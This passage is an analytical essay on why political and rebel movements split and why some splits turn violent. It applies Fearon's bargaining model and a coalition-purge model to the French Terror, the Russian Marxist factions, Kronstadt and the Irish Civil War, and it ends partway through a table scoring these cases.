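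Woldemariam's clearest example is the Eritrean Liberation Front, which fought for independence from Ethiopia. The Front lost territory in 1967 and fell into ideological struggles. Woldemariam found no factionalism during a territorial stalemate from 1971 to 1973, but rapid gains in 1975 set off infighting among the Front's leaders. *Battlefield Outcomes and Rebel Cohesion* (Woldemariam, 2016) calls periods like the one from 1971 to 1973 "cohesive stalemates".

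One period without a split is weak evidence, because if splits were as rare as in the Middle East records, about nine in ten three-year periods would contain none, whatever was happening on the battlefield. The argument therefore depends on the pattern across many organisations. Losses may also be a result of splits rather than their cause, since a divided army fights badly. The gains are harder to explain this way because infighting is unlikely to win territory, which makes the result on gains the more interesting half of his finding.

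Peace talks are another way to study groups that are close to getting something they want. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) note that research seems to link peace processes with rebel fragmentation, but that few studies had tested the link statistically. One exception they cite is Olson Lounsbery and Cook (2011), who found that international mediation in civil wars makes rebel groups more likely to fragment. Talks force members to say whether they would accept a particular deal, and a faction may hope to get better terms on its own.

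Hamas produced a splinter of this kind in 1995. The Islamic National Front accepted the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians and wanted Hamas to stop attacking Israel. It served as a go-between for some years and disappeared after 1999. In this case the pragmatists left. But mediators don't choose wars at random, and groups often negotiate because they are exhausted, so a split during talks isn't necessarily caused by success.

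Stern (2022) argues in *Why Do Rebels Split?* that factions form in centralised rebel groups when leaders keep junior members out of senior decision-making bodies. If he is right, central control may prevent splits only while ambitious members can still expect promotion.

### What the splinter groups do next

Evan Perkoski's *Divided Not Conquered* (2022) classifies armed splinter groups by whether their members left over ideology, leadership or strategy. Groups whose members shared a single grievance were more cohesive, had clearer objectives and survived longer. Those that left over strategy tended to become more lethal. The finding about strategy is relevant to purists and pragmatists, who often agree on the goal but disagree about how to reach it. But Perkoski studied groups that were already armed, and his results give no reason to expect a reform society or a company to turn violent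 when it splits over strategy.

*Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilised rebels after their former groups fragment.

### The findings side by side

Few predictors have been tested on more than one type of organisation, and those that have often give mixed results:

| Predictor | Evidence that it matters | Evidence against, or no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
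| Weak or divided central authority | More splits among protest groups and Middle Eastern organisations | Form of church government made no clear difference |
| Large membership | More splits among denominations | |
| Recent founding | More splits among denominations | |
| Recent merger | Historical cases among denominations | Separate estimate not significant |
| Earlier split | More splits in the Middle East | Fewer at first among denominations |
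| Pressure from outside | Balser's four cases; state attacks on rebels' civilian supporters | State violence against Middle Eastern organisations; wars and immigration for denominations |
| Gains | More splits among African rebels | |
| Losses | More splits among African rebels | |

Divided authority is the explanation with the broadest support. Studies link it to splits in both peaceful protest groups and armed organisations, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some measure flat structures, in which nobody has much authority, and others measure leaderships in which two people are fighting over it.

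There is much less evidence that success causes splits. Woldemariam tests this most directly, but he measures success by territory, and rebels can take a province while still years away from government. He also finds that losses have the same effect, which suggests that upheaval may divide rebels, rather than success in particular. Mediation brings a group closer to a settlement, but a settlement may not give it power. Sutton and Chaves describe a merger as a kind of organisational success that leads to failure, but their own estimates support this only weakly, and a merged church is not near power in the sense of being able to bind outsiders. Gamson measured success as the result of a group's efforts, so his figures can't show whether getting close to success split any groups.

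A proper test would need to measure, every year, how near each organisation was to power, including those that didn't split. It would also have to account for how rare splits are. Even in the Middle East records, an organisation with rival leaders and violent tactics was about three times as likely to stay together in a given year as to split.

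## Why some splits turn violent

Even the winners of a fight between former comrades lose people, money and goodwill that the cause could have used. The political scientist James Fearon considered this kind of waste the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), he asked why two governments that both expect a war to be destructive don't agree beforehand on roughly what the war would give them, and avoid the losses. He wrote about states, but the same question applies to two factions of one movement.

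### Why a deal should exist

In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

More generally, let p be the chance that side A would win, and let a and b be the losses that A and B would suffer from the fighting itself, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize. If both sides are neutral about risk, both would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b than fight. Such a deal exists whenever fighting causes some loss, and the range is wider if the sides dislike risk.

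Fearon measured the losses from fighting relative to how much each side values what they are fighting over. Members who think the whole cause is at stake will see the same number of deaths as a smaller loss, so the range of acceptable deals narrows as a movement gets close to power. But it doesn't disappear, so high stakes alone can't explain why comrades kill each other. Something must also stop them from finding a deal or trusting it.

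### How the deal can fail

One obstacle to a settlement is private information. If both sides are certain of winning the $100, each expects to gain $80 after the cost of fighting, and no split can satisfy them both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe what Japan told them.

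Factions of one movement should be able to judge each other's strength more easily than foreign governments can, because they have worked together for years and can count each side's supporters at a congress. But a vote doesn't show who would take up arms, so strength is still hard to judge where factions have secret or military wings.

A prize such as a throne or the post of party leader may also be impossible to divide. Fearon doubted that this explains much, because people can usually compensate the loser with money or other posts, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because one could later break it. A coin toss for the $100 is worth $50 to each side beforehand, which is better than fighting.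 But the loser of the toss gets nothing by accepting the result and still expects $30 from a fight.

Commitment problems are the most serious of the three obstacles for a movement near power, because taking office changes which faction is stronger. Suppose two factions have 100 to share in each of three years. If they fight, each loses 20 and the winner takes everything from then on. They are evenly matched this year, but faction A is recruiting the new police, and from next year it would win nine fights in ten.

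If faction B fights now, it has an even chance of winning 300 and loses 20 in the fighting, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130. If B waits, it will have only a one in ten chance of winning the remaining 200, so fighting will be worth 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0 and A will be able to keep everything. The most A can offer this year is the whole 100, which is less than 130. B therefore fights, even though an even split every year would have given each side 150. B has reason to fight as long as it expects A to use its new strength to bargain, even if it doesn't believe that A is wicked or plans to attack.

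A could avoid the fight by giving up some of that strength, for instance by letting B appoint half the police. This is harder when the dispute is over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and war followed. Fearon added that the problem arises only if even the smallest possible concession would shift the balance of power sharply. Conceding a post in a new government often shifts it that much, because a post such as minister of the interior usually can't be divided.

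A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Fearon compared it to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Fearon thought a first-strike advantage rarely causes a war by itself, but it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

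His account assumes that each side acts as one, which factions often don't. Keefer (2010), in *Why follow the leader?*, pointed out that leaders who fear being replaced stop their own members and soldiers from acting together, which makes it hard for those members and soldiers to trust the leaders' promises. A faction leader may therefore sign a fair deal but be unable to persuade the faction to accept it.

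### When a coalition removes its own members

A movement's leadership usually contains more than two groups, so it also matters which groups can ally with each other. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Egorov and Sonin restate the model in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), a survey of research on dictatorships.

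Any group with more than half of the members' combined power can remove everybody else, and the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. The same thing can then happen among the survivors. A coalition is stable if it contains no smaller group that could remove the rest and would then be stable itself.

In a group of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third. But if the two strongest removed the weakest, the member with 5 would have a majority of the remaining power and would remove the member with 4. Knowing this, the member with 4 refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so the three stay together.

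If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the original three hold 12 of the 22 units of power. They know their alliance will hold afterwards, so they remove the newcomer, and their shares of the prize rise from 14, 18 and 23 percent to 25, 33 and 42 percent. The newcomer can't save itself by finding an ally, because it would have more than half the power in any smaller group and would then remove whoever had helped it.

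If a fifth member with a power of 20 joins, the group becomes stable again. The other four together have 22 of the 42 units, enough to remove the strongest, but the member with 10 won't help because he would be removed next. Egorov and Sonin use these numbers to describe the Soviet leadership. Stalin is the member with 20, and his death in 1953 left Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, vulnerable. Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin then removed him.

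The economist Gordon Tullock expected a junta to shrink through repeated plots until one man was left, according to a later paper by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. In their model, the purges can stop much earlier because members protect colleagues whose removal would leave them open to being purged themselves. When members have almost equal power, a leadership of three or seven is stable, but a leadership of five would lose two members.

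This result depends mostly on the assumptions that promises don't bind and that removal is final. If promises did bind, the member with 10 could offer the member with 3 a guaranteed 30 percent of the prize, and the two could remove the others. A binding promise between a few leaders therefore changes who is purged, and only a rule that protects everyone would prevent the purge.

The model also includes no losses from removing a member. If removal destroyed part of the prize, Fearon's puzzle would return, because all four members could gain by leaving the strongest a small share instead of removing them, provided something bound that member to the deal.

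The Soviet story illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured the leaders' power in advance, and it is easy to choose numbers that fit a purge afterward. The real trio didn't last, as Khrushchev displaced Malenkov in 1955 and Bulganin in 1958. Egorov and Sonin allow for this in a version where the leader's faction gains one unit of power each period. If the leader's faction starts with 5 units, it reaches 8 after three periods and can defeat the factions with 3 and 4 units together, so those two have to replace the leader before then.

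### Why winners may kill people they could expel

Removal in this model can mean execution or just the loss of all influence. Khrushchev, for example, let both Malenkov and Bulganin live. Egorov and Sonin separately model the choice between killing and sparing a rival. A ruler and a challenger fight, and the winner decides whether to kill the loser. A loser who is spared becomes the next challenger, so killing the loser keeps the winner safe for the next round.

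A ruler who executes rivals gains a reputation for it. Anyone who later overthrows that ruler has more reason to execute them, because a ruler left alive might return to power and kill again. The model therefore has a peaceful outcome, in which everyone spares everyone and two rivals may take turns in power for life, and a bloody one, in which every loser dies. Which outcome a country gets can depend on what its earlier leaders did. By this reasoning, the first execution inside a movement's leadership matters more than the next few, because it changes what everyone expects to happen if they lose.

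It also matters whether losers can credibly give up. A prince with a hereditary claim can't renounce it convincingly, and Egorov and Sonin say that dynastic monarchies have been more likely than military dictatorships to execute former rulers. The founder of a movement may have a similar problem, since followers can still rally around a founder who has signed away any claim to lead.

Egorov and Sonin argue in a separate paper that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes, so the ruler starts to prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. Leaders who have killed some of their critics then have fewer people around them who would point out a mistake.

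### Five conditions that should make violence likelier

These models suggest five conditions under which a split is more likely to become a violent separation. The conditions are deductions from the models, so each needs to be checked separately against the evidence.

Powell argues that violence comes less from a prize that can't be divided than from the lack of a rule people expect others to keep. Royal successions are a useful test, because monarchs who die naturally do so at more or less random times. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a study by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell of 28 European states over 800 years, which found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. But a study of Danish monarchs from 935 to 1849, which Egorov and Sonin cite, found fewer coups once the crown passed automatically to an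 heir. This supports Powell's view, since the throne was no easier to share than before.

Some splits turn violent because the losers have no safe exit. People who expect prison or death if they lose will fight on when others would concede, and winners who expect the losers to come back have a reason to prevent it. A congregation that leaves its denomination can carry on if it keeps its building, but a defeated faction of a ruling party may have nowhere to go that the winners don't control.

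A civil war becomes possible when both factions have armed forces, as in Ireland in 1922. If only one does, a purge is more likely than a war. But two well-armed factions can also deter each other. In Fearon's account, weapons make fighting more damaging and so widen the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Weapons are most dangerous when one side's forces are growing faster than the other's, or when whoever strikes first would gain a lot.

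Splits are more likely to turn violent when no outside authority can restrain both sides. Most reform societies and companies have such an authority in courts that neither faction controls. A movement that takes over a state loses this protection, because its own members now appoint the judges and command the police. Unlike the other four conditions, the lack of an outside authority follows almost directly from winning, and it may be the main reason victory is more dangerous for revolutionaries than for reformers.

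A war or foreign enemy makes dissent look like treason. Leaders can't easily tell a sincere critic from an enemy agent, because an agent would say the same things. Supporters who would normally object to killing a comrade may also accept it as defence. But an enemy can also hold a movement together, as Woldemariam found for rebels in a stalemate.

| Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|
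| Indivisible prize | Factions that could share posts kill each other as often as factions fighting over a single one |
| No safe exit | Winners kill rivals who could emigrate or retire as often as rivals who could not |
| Armed factions | Splits between factions with their own troops are no bloodier than other splits |
| No outside authority | Killings are as common where independent courts work as where they don't |
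| War or outside enemy | Movements kill dissenters as often in peacetime, or mostly after the danger has passed |

Historians disagree about the role of the last of these conditions in the French Terror, which continued after the armies' fortunes had improved. The five conditions are hard to test separately because they tend to occur together. A civil war arms the factions, closes the borders and the courts, and creates an enemy all at once, so a list of bloody revolutions would appear to confirm all five even if only one mattered. The most useful cases are those where only some of the conditions hold.

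### Comrades at war in Congo

In Congo in the late 1990s, victory removed the enemy, but violence followed. In October 1996 an alliance of Congolese rebels, known by its French initials AFDL, rose against the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko with the help of a coalition led by Rwanda. The rebels marched more than 1,500 kilometres in seven months, according to *Why Comrades Go to War*, Georgetown University in Qatar's summary of a book by Philip Roessler and Harry Verhoeven. Chemouni (2018), in *Book Review*, describes the governments behind them, including those of Rwanda, Uganda, Eritrea and Ethiopia, as former liberation movements that shared a pan-African ideal.

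The peace among the victors lasted about fifteen months. By 1998 guards routinely checked people for weapons, even at the Council of Ministers, according to Afridesk, a website on Congolese affairs. That summer the new president, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, ordered out the Rwandan troops who had put him in power, and a new war began within days. It lasted until 2003 and killed between three and five million people, according to African Arguments' *Africa’s Great War Internal Dynamics*.

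This looks much like a commitment problem. While the Rwandan troops stayed, they could remove Kabila, and once they left, Rwanda would lose most of its power over him. Neither side could credibly promise not to use its advantage, both had soldiers, and no court or government had authority over them. Their shared outside enemy was gone, so an outside enemy, at least, isn't necessary for a violent split.

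Foreign sponsors complicate the comparison with other movements. Tamm's *In the Balance* argues that how Rwanda and Uganda distributed their support best explains which rebel groups held together in the Second Congo War and which broke up. Much of the quarrel was also between governments with their own interests. The case shows that former allies can fight despite a shared ideal and a shared victory, but it reveals little about purists and pragmatists because the dispute was mainly over who would control Congo.

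### The argument that ideology causes the killing

In the models, factions calculate what they can get. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that their survey leaves out emotions, religion and culture, and say this doesn't mean that these are unimportant. Many people would explain the violence mainly by ideology. On this view, a faction that is certain it alone speaks for the people, or for God, sees comrades who disagree as traitors and doesn't want a deal with them. The historian François Furet took this position on revolutionary France. In *Interpreting the French Revolution* (1978), he traced the Terror to beliefs about the people's will that were already present in 1789, and rejected the idea that war and rebellion had forced its leaders into it.

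Fearon's arithmetic can include such beliefs. If each side in his example valued destroying the other at $50, on top of the $100, a fight would be worth 0.5 × 150 − 20 = $55 to each, and no split of $100 would give both of them that much. His result that a deal always exists depends on neither side wanting the fight for its own sake, so strong enough hatred would explain violence without problems of trust or information.

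Historians who disagree with Furet usually point out that the beliefs came years before the killing. Timothy Tackett argued in *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015) that the revolutionaries were not violent at first, and that fear, rumour and real conspiracies changed them over several years. If he is right, the conditions listed above help produce the ideology that seems to cause the violence.

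Another way to test the argument is to compare parties that shared a doctrine. In December 1952 Communist Czechoslovakia hanged Rudolf Slánský, until recently the general secretary of its ruling party, after a show trial. At about the same time the French Communist Party turned on André Marty, one of its most senior leaders, and accused him of working with the police. Both parties followed Moscow and used much the same language about traitors, but the French party controlled no courts or prisons, so it could only expel him.

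Furet's side can reasonably reply that many governments control courts and prisons without hanging their own colleagues, so the doctrine must have contributed something. It probably did. A doctrine that treats disagreement as treason makes leaders more willing to kill, and it may explain why some ruling parties purged themselves so thoroughly when others in a similar position did not. But the French Communists had the same doctrine and Marty died at home, so for a movement that hasn't won power, the doctrine matters less than whether anyone in it could kill without being punished.

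## Revolutionary movements: France, Russia and Ireland

Comparing two splits in the same movement is a good way to test the five conditions, because the doctrine and many of the people stay the same. Russian Marxists quarrelled for fourteen years without killing each other, until one faction took over a state. Irish republicans fought a civil war over a treaty in 1922, but their next split, four years later, led only to resignations. Historians know a great deal about how the leaders of the French Revolution came to kill each other, although France offers no such clean contrast. Between October 1793 and July 1794, the revolutionaries executed four groups of their own leaders.

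### Jacobins and Girondins

The revolution's more radical deputies met at the Jacobin Club in Paris. The Girondins and the Montagnards, who later fought each other for control of the republic, both came from the club. The historian Marisa Linton (2014) found that the ideological differences between the two groups look smaller the more closely one examines them.

Their first serious quarrel was about war. In the winter of 1791–92, Jacques-Pierre Brissot, whose allies became known as the Girondins, wanted France to attack the foreign powers that sheltered French émigrés. Maximilien Robespierre opposed him almost alone. Linton (2015) writes in *The Choices of Maximilien Robespierre* that Brissot's supporters accused Robespierre of taking pay from the royal court. France declared war in April 1792. The war went badly, and Robespierre regained his standing because he had warned against it.

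The monarchy fell that August, and a new assembly, the National Convention, had to decide what to do with Louis XVI. Many Girondins wanted to put his sentence to a popular vote, which the Montagnards thought might start a civil war. In January 1793 the Convention voted 387 to 334 for death, with Girondins on both sides. The historian R. R. Palmer, whom World History Encyclopedia cites, pointed out that the Girondins had been among the first to attack the constitutional monarchy and had led the push for war. They became the moderates partly because they then objected to the results of their own policies, such as the king's execution and wartime regulations.

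The groups also disagreed about Paris. The Commune, which governed the city, and the neighbourhood assemblies claimed to speak for the people, while the Girondins denied that one city could overrule deputies from the whole country. Hanson argues in *The Jacobin Republic Under Fire* that the two sides were really divided over who the sovereign people were and how they should exercise their power.

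Armed Parisians settled the question by force. Between 31 May and 2 June 1793 they put pressure on the Convention, and finally surrounded it, until it expelled 29 Girondin deputies and put them under house arrest. The publisher Prudhomme, in *Prudhomme’s Description of the Coup against the Girondins (31 May–2 June 1793)*, put the number under arms on the first day at 300,000, which would have been about half the city's population. He called it a "peaceful insurrection" and thought civil war was becoming less feasible every day, but within weeks four provincial cities were in revolt.

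Nobody had yet executed a deputy. The Jacobins' opponents had lost their places in the club or the assembly, resigned or gone into exile (Jourdan 2014). But over the summer some of the arrested Girondins escaped and joined the revolt, and in July Charlotte Corday, who sympathised with them, stabbed the Montagnard leader Jean-Paul Marat to death. In October the Revolutionary Tribunal, a special court for political crimes, condemned 21 deputies to death, at least one of whom had claimed to belong to no party.

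The Girondins had helped make this possible. According to Linton, they had called for the arrest of other deputies and sent Marat before the Tribunal, and one of them had proposed removing deputies' immunity. From April 1793 the Convention could arrest any of its members.

### Radicals, moderates and Robespierre

The next groups to be executed came from both the purist and pragmatist wings. The Hébertists, who followed the journalist Jacques Hébert, wanted a harsher Terror and drew their strength from the Commune. The Indulgents, around Georges Danton, wanted to scale the Terror back and make peace. The Hébertists went to the guillotine on 24 March 1794, and Danton and his allies followed on 5 April. Hébert and Danton's ally Camille Desmoulins had done much to destroy each other, but their widows embraced at the foot of the guillotine shortly before their own executions.

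Linton thinks the leaders had several motives but that fear made them pitiless. In most cases the Tribunal made some effort to weigh evidence, but in trials of political factions, leaders wrote the accusations, appeared as witnesses and pressed officials for convictions. They couldn't risk an acquittal because a freed rival could take revenge on his accusers, as Marat could when he returned to the Convention after the Tribunal acquitted him in April 1793.

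Robespierre was slower to kill than his reputation suggests. He kept the Tribunal from trying more than seventy deputies who had protested against the Girondins' arrest, and he defended Danton for some time before agreeing to his arrest. On 26 July 1794 he told the Convention that there were conspirators among the Montagnards. He refused to name them, which made many deputies fear they were the ones he meant. They had him arrested the next day, in the revolutionary month of Thermidor, and he and 107 others died within three days. Deputies who had not opposed earlier purges now protected each other. This is roughly what the coalition model predicts, although the model assumes calm calculation and these men were exhausted and frightened.

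The war helped to create the courts and the emergency laws, but the deputies' fear of each other kept them in use. Linton argues that many deputies sincerely supported the laws in early 1793, but that after the Girondins fell they voted for them increasingly out of fear for themselves. The timing supports this. By the spring of 1794 the republic had put down the revolts in the cities and largely driven out the invaders, yet most of the factional executions were still to come.

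Donald Sutherland, a historian who reviewed Linton's book, objected that ideas explain very little in her account and that she is too sympathetic to Robespierre. Linton replied that ideas do matter in it, but that no single ideology caused the Terror. Robespierre had tried to abolish the death penalty in May 1791, so something must have changed his mind in the next two years. That change is also a problem for Furet's view that the causes of the Terror were already present in 1789.

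The winners kept some of the revolution's aims. The Convention abolished slavery in the colonies in February 1794, which Robespierre had long wanted. It had also adopted a democratic constitution in 1793 but suspended it until peacetime. The men who overthrew Robespierre replaced that constitution in 1795, before it ever took effect, with one that restricted the vote.

### Bolsheviks and Mensheviks in exile

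The Russian Social Democratic Labour Party split in 1903 at a congress that met in Brussels and then London, because the party was illegal at home. The delegates disagreed over who could be a member. Vladimir Lenin wanted to admit only people who took part in one of the party's organisations. Julius Martov also wanted to admit people who worked regularly under an organisation's direction. Martov won by 28 votes to 22, but some delegates who had voted with him walked out over other matters, which gave Lenin a majority when the congress chose the editors of the party newspaper. Lenin's supporters became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and Martov's as Mensheviks, from the word for minority.

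The factions formally reunited in 1906 but fought over newspapers, committees and money. In 1910 the Bolsheviks agreed to hand disputed funds to three German Social Democrats to hold in trust, and the factions then quarrelled over that arrangement. In 1912 Lenin's supporters set themselves up as the party.

The Bolsheviks had no principled objection to violence. In June 1907 a Bolshevik gang in Tiflis, now Tbilisi, threw bombs at a coach carrying a bank's cash and killed people in the street, weeks after a party congress had voted against such robberies. They did not bomb Mensheviks, however. Neither faction controlled the police in Geneva or Paris, the losers of any vote could start another newspaper, and the tsar was still an enemy of both.

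When the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, many Mensheviks walked out in protest from the national congress of soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The new government closed Menshevik newspapers and in June 1918 expelled the party from the central soviet. It let the Mensheviks back that November, then arrested them in large numbers in 1921. Martov left for Germany in 1920, and other leaders followed in 1922. Most of the party's leaders survived these years, probably because the government was willing to let them leave the country. Stalin's police killed many former Mensheviks in the 1930s, when it was much harder to leave.

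Historians disagree about whether the dictatorship was already implicit in Lenin's plan of 1903. Leon Trotsky, then his opponent, warned in 1904 that the party organisation would replace the party, the central committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the committee. Richard Pipes also stressed continuity between Lenin's early ideas and his rule. Alexander Rabinowitch found that the Bolshevik party of 1917 was fairly open and argumentative, which suggests that civil war and governing did much to change it. The long non-violent quarrel fits either view, because it doesn't show what the Bolsheviks would have done if they had controlled a police force in 1903.

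### Kronstadt

The sailors of Kronstadt, a naval fortress near Petrograd, were among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917. According to Mett (2023), whose *The Kronstadt Uprising of 1921* is sympathetic to the sailors, they rebelled in March 1921, three months after the civil war ended on the European front.

In Marxists Internet Archive's *The Petropavlovsk Resolution* (1921), the Kronstadt crews demanded immediate new elections by secret ballot because, they said, the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of workers and peasants. They asked for freedom of speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left socialist parties, and for the release of socialist prisoners. They did not ask for the same freedom for liberals or monarchists. *Number 9* (1921) of their newspaper, Kronstadt Izvestia, carried the heading "All power to Soviets, and not parties".

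The Bolsheviks had taken power in 1917 with the slogan "All power to the soviets". The anarchist Alexander Berkman, in *The Kronstadt Rebellion*, argued that the rebels were demanding what the Bolsheviks had promised that October. Another anarchist, Voline (1947), in *Kronstadt Turns Against the Bolshevik Imposture*, traced the quarrel to the weeks after the revolution, when the Kronstadt sailors took the slogan to mean that each local soviet would be independent. The sailors were purists on this question, while the Bolsheviks were pragmatists who thought that soviets without the party in charge would soon fall to the revolution's enemies.

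The government argued that, whatever the sailors intended, the rebellion would help the defeated White armies return, and that foreign ships could reach the fortress once the ice melted. The Red Army took Kronstadt on 17 and 18 March by attacking across the ice. About 8,000 people escaped to Finland, and tribunals sentenced more than 2,000 others to death.

Trotsky later said that raw peasant recruits had replaced the sailors of 1917. But in *Kronstadt 1917–1921* (1983), Israel Getzler found that among sailors with known enlistment dates on the two main rebel battleships, more than nine in ten had joined the navy by 1917. Paul Avrich, in *Kronstadt, 1921* (1970), found that Russian émigrés had hoped for a rising there but found no proof that they had organised it. He sympathised with the rebels but thought the Bolsheviks had reason to put them down. Anarchist writers reject that conclusion.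 The dispute is partly about whether free soviet elections would have produced a socialist democracy or a collapse, which the records of the rebellion cannot settle.

The Bolsheviks' Tenth Congress met during the Kronstadt revolt. Berkman attributes its change of economic policy to the revolt and to similar unrest elsewhere. The congress ended the seizure of peasants' grain but restricted dissent further by banning factions inside the party. The party still held power, although the soviets kept their name and their place in the constitution.

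### The Irish Treaty and the civil war

Irish republicans had fought Britain since 1919 for the republic that their parliament, the Dáil, declared that January. Under the treaty their delegates signed in December 1921, twenty-six counties would instead become the Irish Free State, a self-governing dominion of the British Empire whose members of parliament would swear fidelity to the king. The Royal Navy would keep some ports, and Northern Ireland could stay out of the Free State.

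The Dáil argued mostly about the oath and the republic rather than the border. Arthur Griffith, who had led the delegation, said in Dáil Éireann's *Debate on the Treaty between Great Britain and Ireland* (1922), "I will not sacrifice my country for a form of government." Harry Boland had sworn an oath to the republic and would not break it. He also thought the treaty would have bad consequences. When he asked Michael Collins, who supported it, whether it was a final settlement, Collins said it was not. Boland answered that if Ireland signed a treaty it meant to outgrow, the world would side with England when the Irish next rebelled.

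Few people needed to define a republic while the fighting lasted. According to *Settlements, Schisms and Civil Strife* (Ferriter, 2021), Collins told a journalist in 1920 that nobody had ever defined one.

On 7 January 1922 the Dáil approved the Treaty by 64 votes to 57. Collins immediately proposed a joint committee of both sides to keep order. Mary MacSwiney refused any union with what she called a betrayal. Éamon de Valera, the president, said that the republic would continue until the Irish people themselves ended it.

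In *Why was there a Civil War in Ireland?*, Dorney thinks this political split would probably not have caused a war by itself. But the Irish Republican Army (IRA) split too, and most of its members opposed the Treaty. On 26 March an IRA convention voted to stop obeying the Dáil, and by spring there were two rival armies. They could still make deals, and in Limerick several hundred armed men on each side avoided a battle by dividing the city's barracks between them.

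In May, Collins and de Valera agreed to fight the coming election together and then form a coalition government. The political scientist Bill Kissane argues in History Ireland's *From the outside in* that Britain made the coalition impossible. Two drafts of the new constitution would have let opponents of the Treaty serve as ministers, but Winston Churchill insisted that every minister accept the Treaty in writing, and the final text followed a different draft. On 22 June, IRA men in London assassinated Field Marshal Sir Henry Wilson. The British government then told Collins to clear the Four Courts, the Dublin law courts that anti-Treaty forces had occupied since April, or British troops would do it. Collins's forces opened fire on 28 June with borrowed British artillery.

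Anti-Treaty forces were strongest at the beginning, while the government was building an army with British arms, so they had good reason to attack first. But they were divided and planned to obstruct the government rather than overthrow it. The government attacked first, although it was growing stronger, because Britain had threatened to act if it didn't. This was therefore not a simple commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes.

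Bielenberg and Dorney, in *Death and killing in the Irish Civil War*, made the first systematic count of the dead. They found 1,426 violent deaths in the Free State by 24 May 1923:

| Group | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Pro-Treaty forces | 648 |
| Anti-Treaty forces | 438 |
| Civilians | 336 |
| British forces | 4 |

According to The Irish Times' *How many people died violent deaths in the Irish Civil War?* (2024), historians had usually estimated that between 1,300 and 1,500 people died in the war, though some older figures were much higher. Of the anti-Treaty dead, 41 percent were executed or died in custody. In December 1922 the minister Kevin O'Higgins agreed to the execution without trial of Rory O'Connor, who had been best man at O'Higgins's wedding.

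The location of the deaths supports the condition about armed factions. Bielenberg and Dorney found that the fighting was worst where most of the IRA opposed the Treaty. Clare and Longford, where most of the IRA supported it, were quiet. People there had heard the same arguments about the republic, but the government faced fewer armed opponents.

Historians still disagree about who was defending democracy. Tom Garvin saw the pro-Treaty leaders as democrats who fought men contemptuous of majority rule. Those leaders could point to the June 1922 election, in which parties that accepted the Treaty won nearly 80 percent of the vote. Kissane replies that British pressure shaped the choice, and Ferriter asks whether an election under that pressure was fully free. John Regan challenges the pro-Treaty side's democratic credentials more directly. The Irish Times' *Picking a fight over the rights and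 wrongs of our history* describes his point that Collins blocked demands for parliament to meet that August and passed executive powers to the military command.

### The peaceful split of 1926

After losing the war, Sinn Féin, by now the anti-Treaty party, refused to sit in the Dáil. This began to look futile in late 1925, when its absent members could not influence a dispute over the border, according to QOSHE's *How Fianna Fáil was born out of Sinn Féin’s Irish border dilemma* (2026).

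De Valera had refused to accept the Treaty, but by 1926 he was the pragmatist in his party. On 9 March he asked a special party conference to agree that, if the oath were removed, entering the Dáil would be "a question not of principle but of policy". Father Michael O'Flanagan answered that sending members to a parliament set up by English law was incompatible with the party's fundamental principles. De Valera lost by 223 votes to 218 (Kelly, 2026, *How de Valera set Fianna Fáil in motion 100 years ago*). He resigned as president two days later and founded a new party, Fianna Fáil, in May.

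The oath was still the issue, as in 1922, and the vote was even closer. Many of the people involved had fought on the losing side of the civil war, but their quarrel no longer divided an army. The IRA had already broken with Sinn Féin after its chief of staff, Frank Aiken, admitted that some leaders were considering entering the Dáil, according to The Irish Story's *John Jinks and the collapse of the Fifth Dail*. Neither faction held the government, so neither could imprison the other, and the Free State's police and courts had authority over both. Less was also at stake, because the losing side gave up only the leadership of a party that would not take its seats.

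Defeat had probably taught them caution as well. Some republicans were still violent, however, and gunmen killed O'Higgins in July 1927. The government responded with a law that would have stripped Fianna Fáil of its seats unless its members took the oath. That August, de Valera went to parliament, moved the Bible to the far side of the room, covered the words of the oath with papers and signed. He called the decision "painful and humiliating" and said that refusing would have led to civil war. His party now described the oath as an "empty formula".

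The pro-Treaty winners had largely stopped using the Treaty as a step towards independence. De Valera took office in 1932 and dismantled much of it himself, using the argument Collins had made ten years earlier. A coalition led by Fine Gael, the successor to the pro-Treaty party, declared the republic in 1949. Both sides could therefore claim credit for the republic, but neither achieved Fianna Fáil's main stated aim of uniting the island.

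### Scoring the cases

| Split | Indivisible prize | No safe exit | Armed factions | No outside authority | War or outside enemy | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1793–94 | Partly | Yes | Usually one side | Yes | Yes, but easing | Yes |
| Russian exiles, 1903–17 | No | No | Not against each other | No | Shared enemy | No |
| Mensheviks, 1917–22 | Partly | Partly | One side | Yes | Yes, for most of it | Limited |
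| Kronstadt, 1921 | Partly | Partly | Both | Yes | Just over | Yes |
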